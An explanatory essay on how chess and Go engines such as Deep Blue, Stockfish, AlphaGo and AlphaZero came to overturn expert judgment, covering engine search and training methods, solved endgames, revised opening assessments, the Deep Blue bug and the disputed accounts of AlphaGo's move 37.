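# How chess and Go engines overturned expert judgment, and whether better moral judgment could be recognized

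## How experts and engines judge a position in chess and Go

Chess and Go are board games for two players in which both sides see the whole position and luck plays no part. For most of their history, the strongest human players were the highest authority on which moves were good. Engines, which are programs that choose and evaluate moves, replaced them in chess during the decade after 1997 and in Go from 2016. The engines' choices contradicted what experts believed on many points. The best-known case is move 37 of the second game between the engine AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake.

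In chess and Go, people came to accept judgments that the best players had first rejected, largely because the results of games showed whose judgment was better. It is less clear how people would come to accept such judgments where there is no score, most obviously in ethics. A person or an AI system with better moral judgment than everyone else would presumably reach some verdicts that thoughtful people found wrong, and there would be no game result to show who was right. Whether chess and Go can teach us anything about that case depends on what experts and engines were each doing when they judged a position.

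### The rules a reader needs

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. Many games between strong players end in a draw, and a player who sees checkmate coming usually resigns before it happens. Players measure material in pawns. A knight or bishop is worth about three, a rook five, and a queen nine. A sacrifice gives up material for something harder to measure, such as an attack.

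In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty intersection next to it. At the end, each side scores one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. The second player also receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, and the half point prevents a draw.

Go players number the board's lines inward from the edge. Because the edge forms part of the boundary, enclosing territory takes the fewest stones in the corners, more along the sides and the most in the centre. Traditional teaching gave special importance to the third and fourth lines. A stone on the third line takes territory along the side immediately. A stone on the fourth line gives up some of that territory for influence, meaning strength towards the centre that may or may not prove useful later.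 Anyone can count territory, but the value of influence was a matter of opinion, and the best opinion available was that of professional players.

### Where expert consensus came from

Nobody can calculate from the opening to the end of the game, so experts had to rely on judgment to evaluate openings. In chess, their verdicts accumulated as opening theory, the published body of opinion about the first moves. When a strong player does well with a new move, others copy it and look for an answer, and annotators publish verdicts on the games, such as an exclamation mark for a fine move, a question mark for a mistake, or "White stands slightly better" for a whole line. Go has joseki, standard corner sequences that both sides accept as fair. It also has proverbs, many about shape, which beginners follow long before they understand the reasons for them. One warns against the empty triangle, an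 inefficient arrangement of three stones in a tight L.

Game results corrected expert judgment, but only loosely. A chess game contains dozens of decisions by each side and yields one result, so a win is weak evidence about any single move in it. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, looked for patterns of copying in master-level games played between 1971 and 2019. According to Stanford's summary, *Study reveals how cultural factors influence chess move choice*, the patterns differed by opening. In the Caro-Kann, players picked up moves associated with wins more often than chance would predict. In the Najdorf Sicilian, they copied what top players had played in famous games. In the Queen's Pawn opening, they sometimes chose outlandish moves to unsettle an opponent.

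These frequencies cannot show whether players understood the moves they copied, but the Caro-Kann and Najdorf patterns still differ. A player who copies winning moves is using game results as evidence, even if that evidence is noisy, while a player who copies a move because a champion played it is relying on the champion's judgment. If the champion was wrong, the error spreads with the move. Expert consensus before engines included both kinds of copying, in unknown proportions.

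### What an engine computes

Five engines come up repeatedly in what follows:

- Deep Blue (1997), IBM's chess machine, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match.
- Stockfish (since 2008) is a free chess engine that volunteers develop in the open. It took its 19th title in the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.
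- AlphaGo (2015) beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October of that year and Lee Sedol 4–1 the next March.
- AlphaZero (2017), also from DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone.
- KataGo (2019), David Wu's project, is the strongest open-source Go engine by the reckoning of Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*.

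Every position in chess or Go has a true value, the result that follows if both sides play perfectly. In principle a computer could find it by working back from every possible ending, but there are far too many sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates that chess offers about 35 legal moves at each turn and lasts about 80 turns, while Go offers about 250 and lasts about 150. That makes roughly $10^{123}$ possible sequences in chess and $10^{360}$ in Go. People have done the whole calculation only for chess positions with very few pieces, and they store the answers in endgame tablebases. In other positions an engine must skip moves that look unpromising, stop after some number of moves, and estimate who stands better. This estimate is the engine's evaluation.

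The classic chess engines combined a very large search with a fairly simple estimate of a position's value. The search assumes that each side picks its best option. Suppose White has two candidate moves. After the first, Black's best reply leaves White half a pawn ahead. After the second, the engine finds a reply that leaves White a full pawn behind. It can drop the second move without checking Black's other replies, because this one already makes the move worse for White than the first. This method is called alpha-beta search, and with many refinements it let engines look far ahead.

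At the end of each line the engine applied its hand-written evaluation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the version in Stockfish 8. The program turned a position $s$ into a list of features $\phi(s)$ (material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety, possession of both bishops and so on), gave each feature a weight, and added up:

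$$v(s,w) = \phi(s)^\top w$$

In a made-up example, an extra pawn adds 1.0, the pair of bishops adds 0.4, and an exposed king subtracts 0.9, for a total of +0.5 pawns. People chose the features and set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

The older engines had expert consensus built into them. Hsu's slides on the chip he designed for Deep Blue, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, list among his aims including every evaluation term found in chess books, then adding terms to counter known computer weaknesses. Deep Blue's advantage over Kasparov was that it could apply those terms to about 200 million positions a second, while *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives a figure of two a second for Kasparov. Such an engine could refute an expert on a specific line of play by finding a reply the expert had missed. It provided much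 weaker evidence on general questions, such as how much a pair of bishops is worth, because chess experts had supplied most of the answer in advance.

### Policy, value and self-play

This recipe never worked in Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write successful rules of thumb for the game, and programs had to learn the knowledge instead. AlphaGo learned it with neural networks, which are large functions whose adjustable numbers are tuned on examples during training. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, which guides the moves the search considers. A value network predicts who will win from a given position.

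Silver, Huang and their team began AlphaGo's training by teaching a policy network to predict human experts' moves. After training on 30 million positions from an online Go server, it predicted the move played 57% of the time, compared with a previous best of 44.4%. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favor moves that led to wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, they trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. In an earlier attempt using complete human games, the network memorized the games instead of learning to assess positions, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result.

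At the board, AlphaGo combined the two networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of future moves over many simulated lines of play. At each step of a simulation the program follows the move $a$ with the largest sum

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation of the lines that have gone through the move so far, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The search at first favors moves that the policy network rates highly, but this bonus shrinks with every visit, so the choice depends increasingly on $Q$. When the simulations stop, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

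In AlphaGo's search, the policy network trained to imitate human moves worked better than the stronger network produced by self-play. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-play network concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore still selected moves to consider largely as humans do, but its evaluations of the resulting positions came from games it had played against itself.

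AlphaZero did without the human games. It has a single network, which outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$ together, and it learns in a loop:

1. The network starts with random numbers, so its first games are close to random play.
2. In each position of a game against itself, it runs a search of 800 simulations. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program draws its move from them.
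3. When the game ends, the rules supply a result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss below, and the adjusted network plays the next games.

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the actual one. The second pulls the network's initial assessment of each move towards the assessment the search produces by looking ahead. The third only keeps the network's numbers, $\theta$, from growing too large. Training uses no human opinions about good chess. The only outside correction comes from the rules, which determine the legal moves and score the final position.

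After nine hours of training, in which it played 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero played a hundred games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied far more on the quality of each estimate. During training, AlphaZero also arrived at each of the twelve openings that people play most, and played them often. It did this without access to human opening theory, which gives some support to expert consensus on at least those openings.

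The value $v$ estimates how the game will go between players like the engine itself, and it may differ from the true value under perfect play. Haque and colleagues give a reason to think it does. When these engines play themselves, sometimes Black wins and sometimes White, but with perfect play on both sides the result would be the same every time.

KataGo uses the same kind of loop with richer feedback. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board as well as the winner. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the prediction error shows up in that corner, whereas the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. A score such as "Black is ahead by two points" is also closer to the way Go players talk than a winning chance of 61%. Chess engines still report evaluations in pawns by convention,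 but the meaning of the unit has changed. Since Stockfish 15.1, an evaluation of +1 has meant a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent, whatever the material.

### Measuring who plays better

Comparing players needs a common scale, and both games use the Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds another's by $D$ points, the first player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

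$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

For a gap of 230 rating points, $10^{-230/400}$ is about 0.27, and $1/1.27$ is about 0.79, so the stronger player should score about 79% of the available game points. Ratings are calculated from results alone, so nobody has to agree on why one player is better or whether a particular move was good.

The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap, and the Stockfish developers used it that way to choose between two kinds of judgment. In August 2020 they had a small neural network that could replace the hand-written evaluation without changing the alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games between the two versions. The network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a score of 63%, which corresponds to a gap of about 93 points. The losing version used chess concepts that experts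 had written by hand and that the project had tested and tuned for years. The developers kept both evaluations for a while and deleted the hand-written one in 2024, with Stockfish 16.1. Version 19, released in September 2026, learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method.

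## Chess assessments that engines overturned

Stockfish's developers learned from their test which evaluation played better overall, but not whether any single belief about chess was right. Computers overturned some beliefs by working out the true value of a position, and those reversals are final. Other reversals rest on estimates, because strong players came to agree with newer engines that evaluated a position differently from older ones.

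### Endings that computers solved

An endgame tablebase covers one set of pieces at a time, such as White's king and two bishops against Black's king and knight. The program that builds it works backward from checkmate:

1. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks every position in which Black's king stands in checkmate.
3. It takes back White's moves. If White can move from some position into a marked one, that position is a win for White, and the program marks it as well.
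4. It takes back Black's moves. Here the program marks a position only if every legal move leads to a marked position, because Black would choose any escape that existed.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, counting the moves as it goes, until a full pass marks nothing new.

If a position remains unmarked, White cannot force a win from it. When a capture is possible, the program looks up the result in the table for the smaller set of pieces, so that table has to be built first.

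Five pieces can stand on 64 squares in about a billion ways ($64^5$). If there are no pawns, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the result, so the program can keep one king inside a triangle of ten squares and store about 168 million arrangements ($10 \times 64^4$). Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, traces the method to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who pointed out in 1965 that a computer could store every such position and work back through them all. The method needs only the rules, with no evaluation, and it checks every defence, including those no human would consider.

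In the 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, applied it to endings with five pieces, including two bishops against a knight with no pawns. The bishops can force mate against a bare king, so White wins if it can trap the knight. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published an analysis in 1851, and for over a century the accepted view was that Black could draw with a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the attacker cannot break. The endgame scholar John Roycroft questioned their analysis in 1972, but in 1981 the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman still listed the key position as unresolved but "probably a draw".

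Thompson's 1983 results and a separate computer analysis that Roycroft published in 1984 both refuted Kling and Horwitz. The bishops generally win, although it can take up to 66 moves. NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a note on a change to Stockfish's code, gives a win in 45 moves for the position that players had believed drawn. White first takes several moves to force Black out of the fortress in one corner, then must play precisely to stop Black from rebuilding it in another.

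The grandmaster Raymond Keene had already won this ending in Alicante in 1975, when it was still considered a theoretical draw. He recalled in *Brace of bishops* (The Spectator, 1991) that he had no idea of the correct strategy, simply crowded the black king and knight towards a corner, and won the knight in 25 moves. His win did not change the theory, because his opponent might have defended badly, and only a calculation that covered every defence could rule that out.

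These long wins conflicted with the fifty-move rule of FIDE, the International Chess Federation, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Analysts already knew of a few endings that needed longer, and in 1984 FIDE allowed 100 moves for a short list of them. In 1989, as ChessBase's *A Game That Outlasted the Day (4)* recounts, it cut the allowance to 75. By then the list included two bishops against a knight, whose longest win fitted inside the new limit. But computers kept finding endings that needed still more moves, and in 1992 FIDE abolished the exceptions and went back to fifty. A perfect defender can therefore claim a draw in the longest of these proved wins. But in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, a player can claim the tablebase result once seven or fewer pieces remain, however many moves it would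 take.

Thompson also overturned the verdict that queen against two bishops is a draw, which Alessandro Salvio gave in 1634 and Giovanni Lolli agreed with in 1763. Thompson found wins of up to 71 moves. In other endings his tables confirmed human analysis, such as Alfred Crosskill's 1864 claim that winning with rook and bishop against rook could take more than fifty moves.

A case from Latvia is more instructive because one analyst had been right against the consensus. Friedrich Amelung, a chess editor in Riga, argued in the 1900s that a rook and bishop beat two knights, but he died in 1909, before he could win people over. Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, wrote in 1940 that the stronger side had excellent chances but that Amelung's claim that the defence was hopeless seemed untrue. Stiller later used a parallel computer to analyse six-piece endings, covering 7.7 billion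 positions and finding one win that took 243 moves. He concluded that Amelung's work deserved renewed credit for its accuracy.

Thompson's proofs came without explanations, and Stiller notes that people found the winning method in some of the reversed endings very hard to understand. Even so, the *Encyclopedia of Chess Endings* incorporated some of Thompson's analysis, and the grandmaster John Nunn based two books on it.

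### The advance of the rook's pawn

Tablebases still cover only positions with seven or fewer pieces, and a game starts with 32. Before the late endgame, players must rely on evaluations, which changed sharply after AlphaZero.

Joshua Doknjas, a Canadian chess master, describes the change in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* (2022) and the book *The AI Revolution in Chess*. He compares "older" engines, which use hand-written evaluations and include Stockfish up to version 11, with "newer" ones, which use neural networks. He says they differ most in positions where one side has slow, lasting pressure but no immediate way to break through. The older engines often overestimated the extra pawn or piece the other side had in return, and they tended to overrate a queen against a rook and bishop.

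The best-known change concerns the pawn in front of the rook on the h-file. Chess players name squares by file, a to h from White's left, and by rank, 1 to 8 from White's side, so "3.h4" means that White advances this pawn two squares on move three. (N stands for knight, and three dots mark a move by Black.) Beginners learn to bring out their pieces first and leave the edge pawns alone, but the newer engines gave high scores to pushing the h-pawn to h5 and h6, especially when Black's bishop stands on g7 next to the castled king. A pawn on h6 drives the bishop back to the corner and controls g7, so the king has fewer escape squares and Black has to watch for checkmate on the back rank for the rest of the game.

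Doknjas says players had always known the idea of advancing the h-pawn, but the newer engines rated it more highly. White's 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 g6 3.h4, played against the Grünfeld Defence, became much more popular from 2019, when leading players were widely using neural engines. His example is Paravyan against Wagner, Moscow 2020, in which White could either capture on g6 or push to h6 on move ten. Most older engines preferred the capture, after which Doknjas thinks Black's chances are no worse than White's. Paravyan pushed, did not move his king's knight until move 24, and won.

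The timing is consistent with engines having made the move popular, but a move can become popular without being best. Black has done well against 3.h4 too. At the 2021 World Cup, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, beat Vladimir Fedoseev as Black in this line, while Sam Shankland beat Peter Svidler as White. One of Black's most logical replies, a set-up from the Benoni Defence, makes the pawn on h4 look like a weakness. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who plays the line with both colours, brought a new move order for Black to the 2021 Candidates tournament. The engines persuaded grandmasters that the move deserved serious study, but that does not show it gives White an advantage.

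Evidence of AlphaZero's influence on the best players goes beyond move statistics. Carlsen himself named it as an inspiration for his play in 2019. Top players spend most of their study time preparing openings with engines, so changes in engine evaluations quickly affect their games. Sometimes they affect how players defend. Doknjas describes a game in which Anish Giri used preparation from neural engines, including advancing his own rook's pawn down the board, to neutralize Ding Liren's pressure in the Catalan opening.

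### One line that fell and one that AlphaZero confirmed

The Catalan also provides a clear example of an overturned assessment. In one sharp line, Black captures a pawn on c4, defends the capturing pawn with 7...b5, and after 8.a4 b4 9.Nfd2 plays 9...c6. White regains the pawn on c4, but Black's queen takes another on d4. Black is then a pawn ahead, with undeveloped pieces and an exposed queen. Older engines rated Black's position favorably. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's leading players, had already reached good positions with 7...b5 before he played it against Alexander Grischuk at the 2019 Moscow Grand Prix. Grischuk had noticed that his computer gave "conflicting evidence" about these middlegames, and used his own judgment to decide that White's pressure was worth more than the pawn. He slowly increased the pressure, with a quiet king move that Doknjas thinks he had prepared with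 a neural engine, and won.

That game is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to Doknjas, Grischuk went slightly wrong on move 25, and Nakamura could have reached a satisfactory position by replying 25...c5. But other games support the same conclusion. Leela got crushing positions against Stockfish from this line in two games in 2019. In correspondence chess, where both players analyse with engines, White got a decisive attack in one game and a clear advantage in another, but made little progress with a different plan in a third. Doknjas concludes that 9...c6 is "highly dubious".

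Only that branch failed. Later in 2019 Carlsen answered the same position with 9...Nd5 and the new move 11...Ba6 in a game against Ding. Black now gave up a pawn for fast development instead of holding on to an extra one. Carlsen won, and said afterwards that he had prepared the idea for his 2018 world championship match but never used it. Doknjas credits neural engines with influencing the idea, and writes that it arguably revived the whole 7...b5 variation for practical purposes. Boris Gelfand soon found a critical test of it, another advance of the h-pawn, which gave White a clear advantage in a 2020 correspondence game. Assessments of this opening can keep changing in this way, whereas a tablebase verdict on two bishops against a knight cannot.

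Later engines supported Vladimir Kramnik's judgment that the Berlin Defence was sound, which engines of his day had disputed. The opening begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 Nf6 and often leads to an early exchange of queens. Kramnik relied on it as Black when he took the world title from Kasparov in 2000. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, an article about using the program to explore altered rules of chess, reports that engines before that match scored the resulting endgame about one pawn in White's favor. Modern engines rate most of these positions as equal, and AlphaZero favors the opening. When the researchers sampled opening lines from its move probabilities after 1.e4, the Berlin came up so often that it made a spike in their chart. Kramnik assessed games for the same research project, so he was not disinterested, but the later evaluations do not depend on his opinion.

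The same researchers tested a more basic belief, the values that beginners learn for the pieces. They took positions from fast games that AlphaZero played against itself and tried to predict each result $z$ from the material alone. Their formula was

$$g_w(s) = \tanh(w^\top d)$$

where $d$ lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side has, and $w$ holds a weight for each. The function $\tanh$ squeezes the total into the range from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Fitting the weights to the games gave roughly the traditional values, with a bishop worth somewhat more than a knight. AlphaZero had learned without any human instruction about material, so this is real support for the old teaching, at least as an average over many positions.

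AlphaZero also revived, and perhaps vindicated, minority opinions. In one sharp position in the French Defence, nearly everyone moved the knight from b8 to c6. David Bronstein, a leading Soviet grandmaster of the 1950s, had suggested a6 instead, but hardly anyone had explored the idea. AlphaZero played Bronstein's move against Stockfish.

### AlphaZero's plan in the Queen's Indian

The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan wrote *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero's games. Sadler returned to several of these games in *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, his report on a 2019 match between Stockfish and the neural engine AllieStein. One of them is a Queen's Indian Defence that AlphaZero won against Stockfish.

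After eleven moves White has a knight on g5, close to Black's castled king, and can regain a pawn at once by capturing on d5. AlphaZero played 12.h4 instead. When Black attacked the knight with 12...h6, AlphaZero left it there and captured on d5 with its other knight. If Black takes the knight on g5, White's h-pawn recaptures, opening the h-file for the rook on h1 to attack the king. After an exchange of knights on d5, AlphaZero played 15.a4, advancing the pawn on the far side of the board by one square.

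Sadler writes that he took some time to understand this last move, particularly because none of his engines rated it highly. The move clears a3 so that the rook on a1 can go to a3 and then along the third rank to f3, where it joins the attack. Sadler found this plan as the answer to the natural reply 15...a6. He later got AlphaZero's analysis, which contained the same idea, with 16.Ra3 followed by g4, Rf3 and a knight sacrifice on f7. At the end of that line AlphaZero gave White an expected score of 88.7%. By the Elo formula, a player would expect that score against an opponent rated about 360 points lower.

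In the actual game, Stockfish replied 15...Qd7, which Sadler calls unnatural, and the rook never made the journey. AlphaZero castled queenside, attacked by other means and won in 49 moves. Sadler felt that the plan with 12.h4 left Black's position "more or less unplayable".

The 2019 match allowed a partial test, because its organizers had the engines play the same opening twice, each taking White once. Both could have played 12.h4 but captured on d5 immediately. AllieStein later tried a milder version of AlphaZero's attack and drew in 88 moves. Stockfish advanced its central pawns and won by checkmate on move 34. AllieStein was a neural engine, so the disagreement is not simply between older and newer engines. Stockfish's quick win with another plan also makes it harder to credit AlphaZero's success to 12.h4 in particular, since Black may be in trouble whatever White does. AlphaZero's plan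 is clearly strong, but nobody has shown that it is the best one.

Another of AlphaZero's discoveries puzzled Sadler for longer. In a Grünfeld line he had studied very seriously, AlphaZero, playing Black, pushed a pawn to f4, where White could take it. For some time he could not tell whether the sacrifice worked or the engine was gambling in a position it had scored as bad. Carlsen later tried it in a fast game against Wesley So, which Sadler takes as a sign that it has some value. In the two games of the 2019 match that repeated the line, Black drew one and lost the other.

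A grandmaster can still judge a position better than an engine. In the third game of that match, Stockfish scored a King's Indian position as exactly level after 19 moves. Sadler judged that White had an extremely serious advantage, because the pawn structure gave White's pieces an excellent square on d4 and Black could not stop a breakthrough on the queenside. AllieStein, playing White, won the game.

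### The Deep Blue bug

People can also make the opposite mistake of seeing depth in a machine's bad move. The usual example comes from the first game of Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, played on 3 May. Kasparov had a winning position. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* shows Deep Blue moving a rook to d1 on move 44 and resigning after Kasparov's next move.

Murray Campbell, one of the three IBM scientists who designed Deep Blue, explained the rook move in a public radio interview, *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014). He said the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it play a random move instead. The move was "really bad", and the team resigned at once. Campbell had earlier told the story to Nate Silver, whose 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* made it widely known.

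Feng-hsiung Hsu, Campbell's colleague, had mentioned the bug a decade before that in *Behind Deep Blue* (2002). A forum discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, quotes him as saying that a team member had "already fixed the bug responsible for the last move in game one". Hsu also described an earlier fault in Deep Blue Jr, a related program, which once gave up a pawn at random because of an error in how it handled its thinking time. Two of the machine's designers therefore attest to the bug, but the claim that it made the move random comes from Campbell.

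Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) puts the team's repair after game four, while The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* puts it before game two. Hsu's remark fits the earlier date better because it comes in his account of the second game.

The claim that the bug changed the match has much less support. Silver, quoted in Boyd (2015), argued that Kasparov decided the odd move "must be a sign of superior intelligence". Campbell had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it. He called the effect on Kasparov "my theory" and said he did not know whether it was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, whom Kasparov had authorized to speak for him, told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no influence on his later play. The best evidence that anyone saw depth in the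 move concerns outside analysts rather than Kasparov. According to Nautilus's summary of Hsu's book, they were split over whether the move was weak or part of an obscure strategy.

Some retellings also confuse two different moves. Finley, writing in Wired, linked the bug in the first game to grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for a refined move "of defending while ahead". Deep Blue was losing that game, so Seirawan was almost certainly talking about a move from another game, probably the second. Kasparov's suspicions of human help also centred on the second game, specifically Deep Blue's 36th move, according to ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*.

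Kasparov resigned that second game, and analysts reported the same night that he could have drawn. According to Greengard, Kasparov had set the kind of trap that computers always fell into, and Deep Blue had avoided it with a very strong move. When it later played a bad move that seemed to allow a draw, Kasparov did not look for one because he was convinced the machine would not have permitted it. Greengard said that against a human opponent, Kasparov would have assumed a miscalculation and tried for the draw. Campbell also theorizes that Kasparov overestimated Deep Blue in this position, though he disagrees with Greengard about what had impressed Kasparov. If they are right, Kasparov lost half a point through deference, which means adopting a judgment because of who or what made it, without seeing why it is right.

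## The successive verdicts on AlphaGo's move 37

If Campbell and Greengard are right, Kasparov credited a machine with more calculation than it had done. Nineteen years later, some of the experts who watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol made the opposite assumption, that a strange move from a program was probably bad. They changed their minds about move 37 within hours, and in one case within seconds. The move has since become the stock example of an engine's judgment surpassing that of experts, though people often get the details wrong when they retell it.

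### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March 2016. In the second game, a day later, it played Black and moved first, so move 37 was its nineteenth stone. Lee had a single white stone on the fourth line of the right side, in a largely open part of the board. AlphaGo played diagonally next to it on the fifth line, at the point P10.

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a move that presses an enemy stone towards the edge. The defender usually replies by pushing along underneath, which gives the defender territory and the attacker a wall facing the centre. Professionals knew this exchange well when the enemy stone stood on the third line. Each stone the defender adds there secures the two points between it and the edge, and players considered the attacker's fourth-line wall fair compensation. Against a fourth-line stone, each stone the defender adds secures three points,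 while the attacker's wall is only one line higher. The web page *Move 37* gives the traditional view that a fifth-line stone is too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence.

The rule had exceptions. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, from the day of the game, one player pointed out that the Japanese professional Takemiya had played similar moves on the sixth line when he was building a huge centre, and would probably have approved. But AlphaGo had no such centre to build on at move 37, and most professionals would not have considered the move.

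Move 37 also followed some odd earlier choices, which Kierulf (2016) lists in *AlphaGo Don't Care*. At move 13 AlphaGo played elsewhere when professionals would first have extended along the bottom. At move 15 it played a peep, a move that threatens to cut between the opponent's stones, which players normally save for much later in the game. It added another stone there at move 29. Kierulf thought the shoulder hit at move 37 made these earlier moves work together, and he noted that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in that area.

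### What people said during the game

Michael Redmond, an American nine-dan professional, the top rank, commentated on the English broadcast with Chris Garlock, the managing editor of the *American Go E-Journal*. A reporter at the hotel wrote that one commentator, "himself a very talented Go player", called the move very surprising, and that the other then chuckled and said, "I thought it was a mistake." The description fits Redmond, so the second remark was Garlock's.

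Many later pages attribute the broadcaster's aside to Redmond, making it look like the verdict of a leading professional. *Move 37* makes this mistake and also misplaces the stone at K10, the exact centre of the board. DevPulse's *Move 37* combines the two remarks into a single quotation from Redmond, and wrongly states that Lee won the first game and played Black in the second.

Even Garlock may have meant by "mistake" that the stone was misplaced, not that the move was bad. One viewer remembers Redmond putting the stone on his demonstration board and then shifting it, as if someone had relayed the move wrongly. In Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a rough machine transcript of the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo* that does not identify the speakers, the comments are mostly puzzled. One speaker says he doesn't know whether the move is good or bad, and another calls it exciting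 and original. In an interview with the American Go E-Journal the day after the game, Redmond said the move had surprised him, but did not say he had thought it bad.

Other players were reportedly harsher. A participant in emeraldemon's thread had seen comments that Gu Li, one of China's strongest players, laughed with other professionals at one of AlphaGo's moves and rated it well below top professional level. The participant asked whether this was the shoulder hit, and another assumed it was. This is hearsay, but it is the closest thing on record to a top professional dismissing the move.

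Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, gave the clearest condemnation. He was judging the match and had also been advising DeepMind. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* quotes his description, in the documentary, of his first reaction: "It's just bad; we don't know why; it's just bad." Fan was describing a rule that professionals followed without being able to say why.

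According to the reporter, Fan changed his mind after about ten seconds, when he saw how the stone connected with the eighteen that AlphaGo had already played. He called the move beautiful, and later compared Black's stones to a network. He reversed his verdict long before AlphaGo won the game, and for a reason that other players could examine. But he also said in the film that although humans thought the move was bad, "for AlphaGo, why not?" He had lost to the program five times in the formal match and had played it for months since, so he had grounds to expect some merit in its odd moves, and he probably changed his mind partly out of deference to it.

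Lee was the last of them to see the move. According to the film, he had gone out to smoke, and the DeepMind programmer Aja Huang placed the stone while he was away. The reporter instead has Lee leave after seeing the move, and quotes a commentator's guess that he had gone to wash his face "just to recover". The film is more likely to be right, because Fan, who was in the match room as judge, seems to be narrating at that point.

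Accounts also differ on how long Lee took to reply. According to the film, he took more than twelve minutes, when one or two would have been normal. The reporter put it at nearly fifteen, but the two may have started counting at different moments. Lee said in an interview for the film that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative.

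### One in 10,000

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, says in the film that he looked up the program's own figures and found a probability of one in 10,000 that a human player would have chosen move 37. This figure, which is usually repeated with the story, came from the policy network. The film says that the human games used to train that network came from strong amateurs on the internet, so the figure estimates how likely players like those were to choose the move, not AlphaGo's chance of winning.

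The figure also shows how much work the search had to do. In the search formula given earlier, a move's bonus is proportional to $P/(1+N)$, its policy probability over one plus its visits. Suppose that the network gave the most natural move a probability of 0.3 and that both moves had the same average evaluation. The bonus for the natural move would fall to that of the untried shoulder hit when

$$\frac{0.3}{1+N} = 0.0001,$$

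which is after about 3,000 visits. The real numbers would differ, but Redmond, who had talked to the programmers, described the move in the same way, as one on the edge of AlphaGo's search. Since AlphaGo went on to choose it, the search must have evaluated the resulting positions more highly than the alternatives.

Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the program can "overwhelm that bias" towards human-like moves when it finds better outcomes. Move 37 was therefore not a copy of anything common in human play, but that does not establish whether it was better than the moves humans would have played.

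### How the move came to have won the game

Immediately after the game, people gave several explanations for Lee's defeat, and move 37 was not prominent in them. Lee told the press that it was a clear loss and that he had never felt ahead. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game, when AlphaGo built up a small advantage after "a few slack moves" by Lee. In the match log on Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed Lee's mistakes in overtime, when a player has only a minute for each move. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident from about halfway through, when professional commentators could not tell who was leading. A few days later, Maddison said that it is generally hard to decide which moves in a Go game are decisive.

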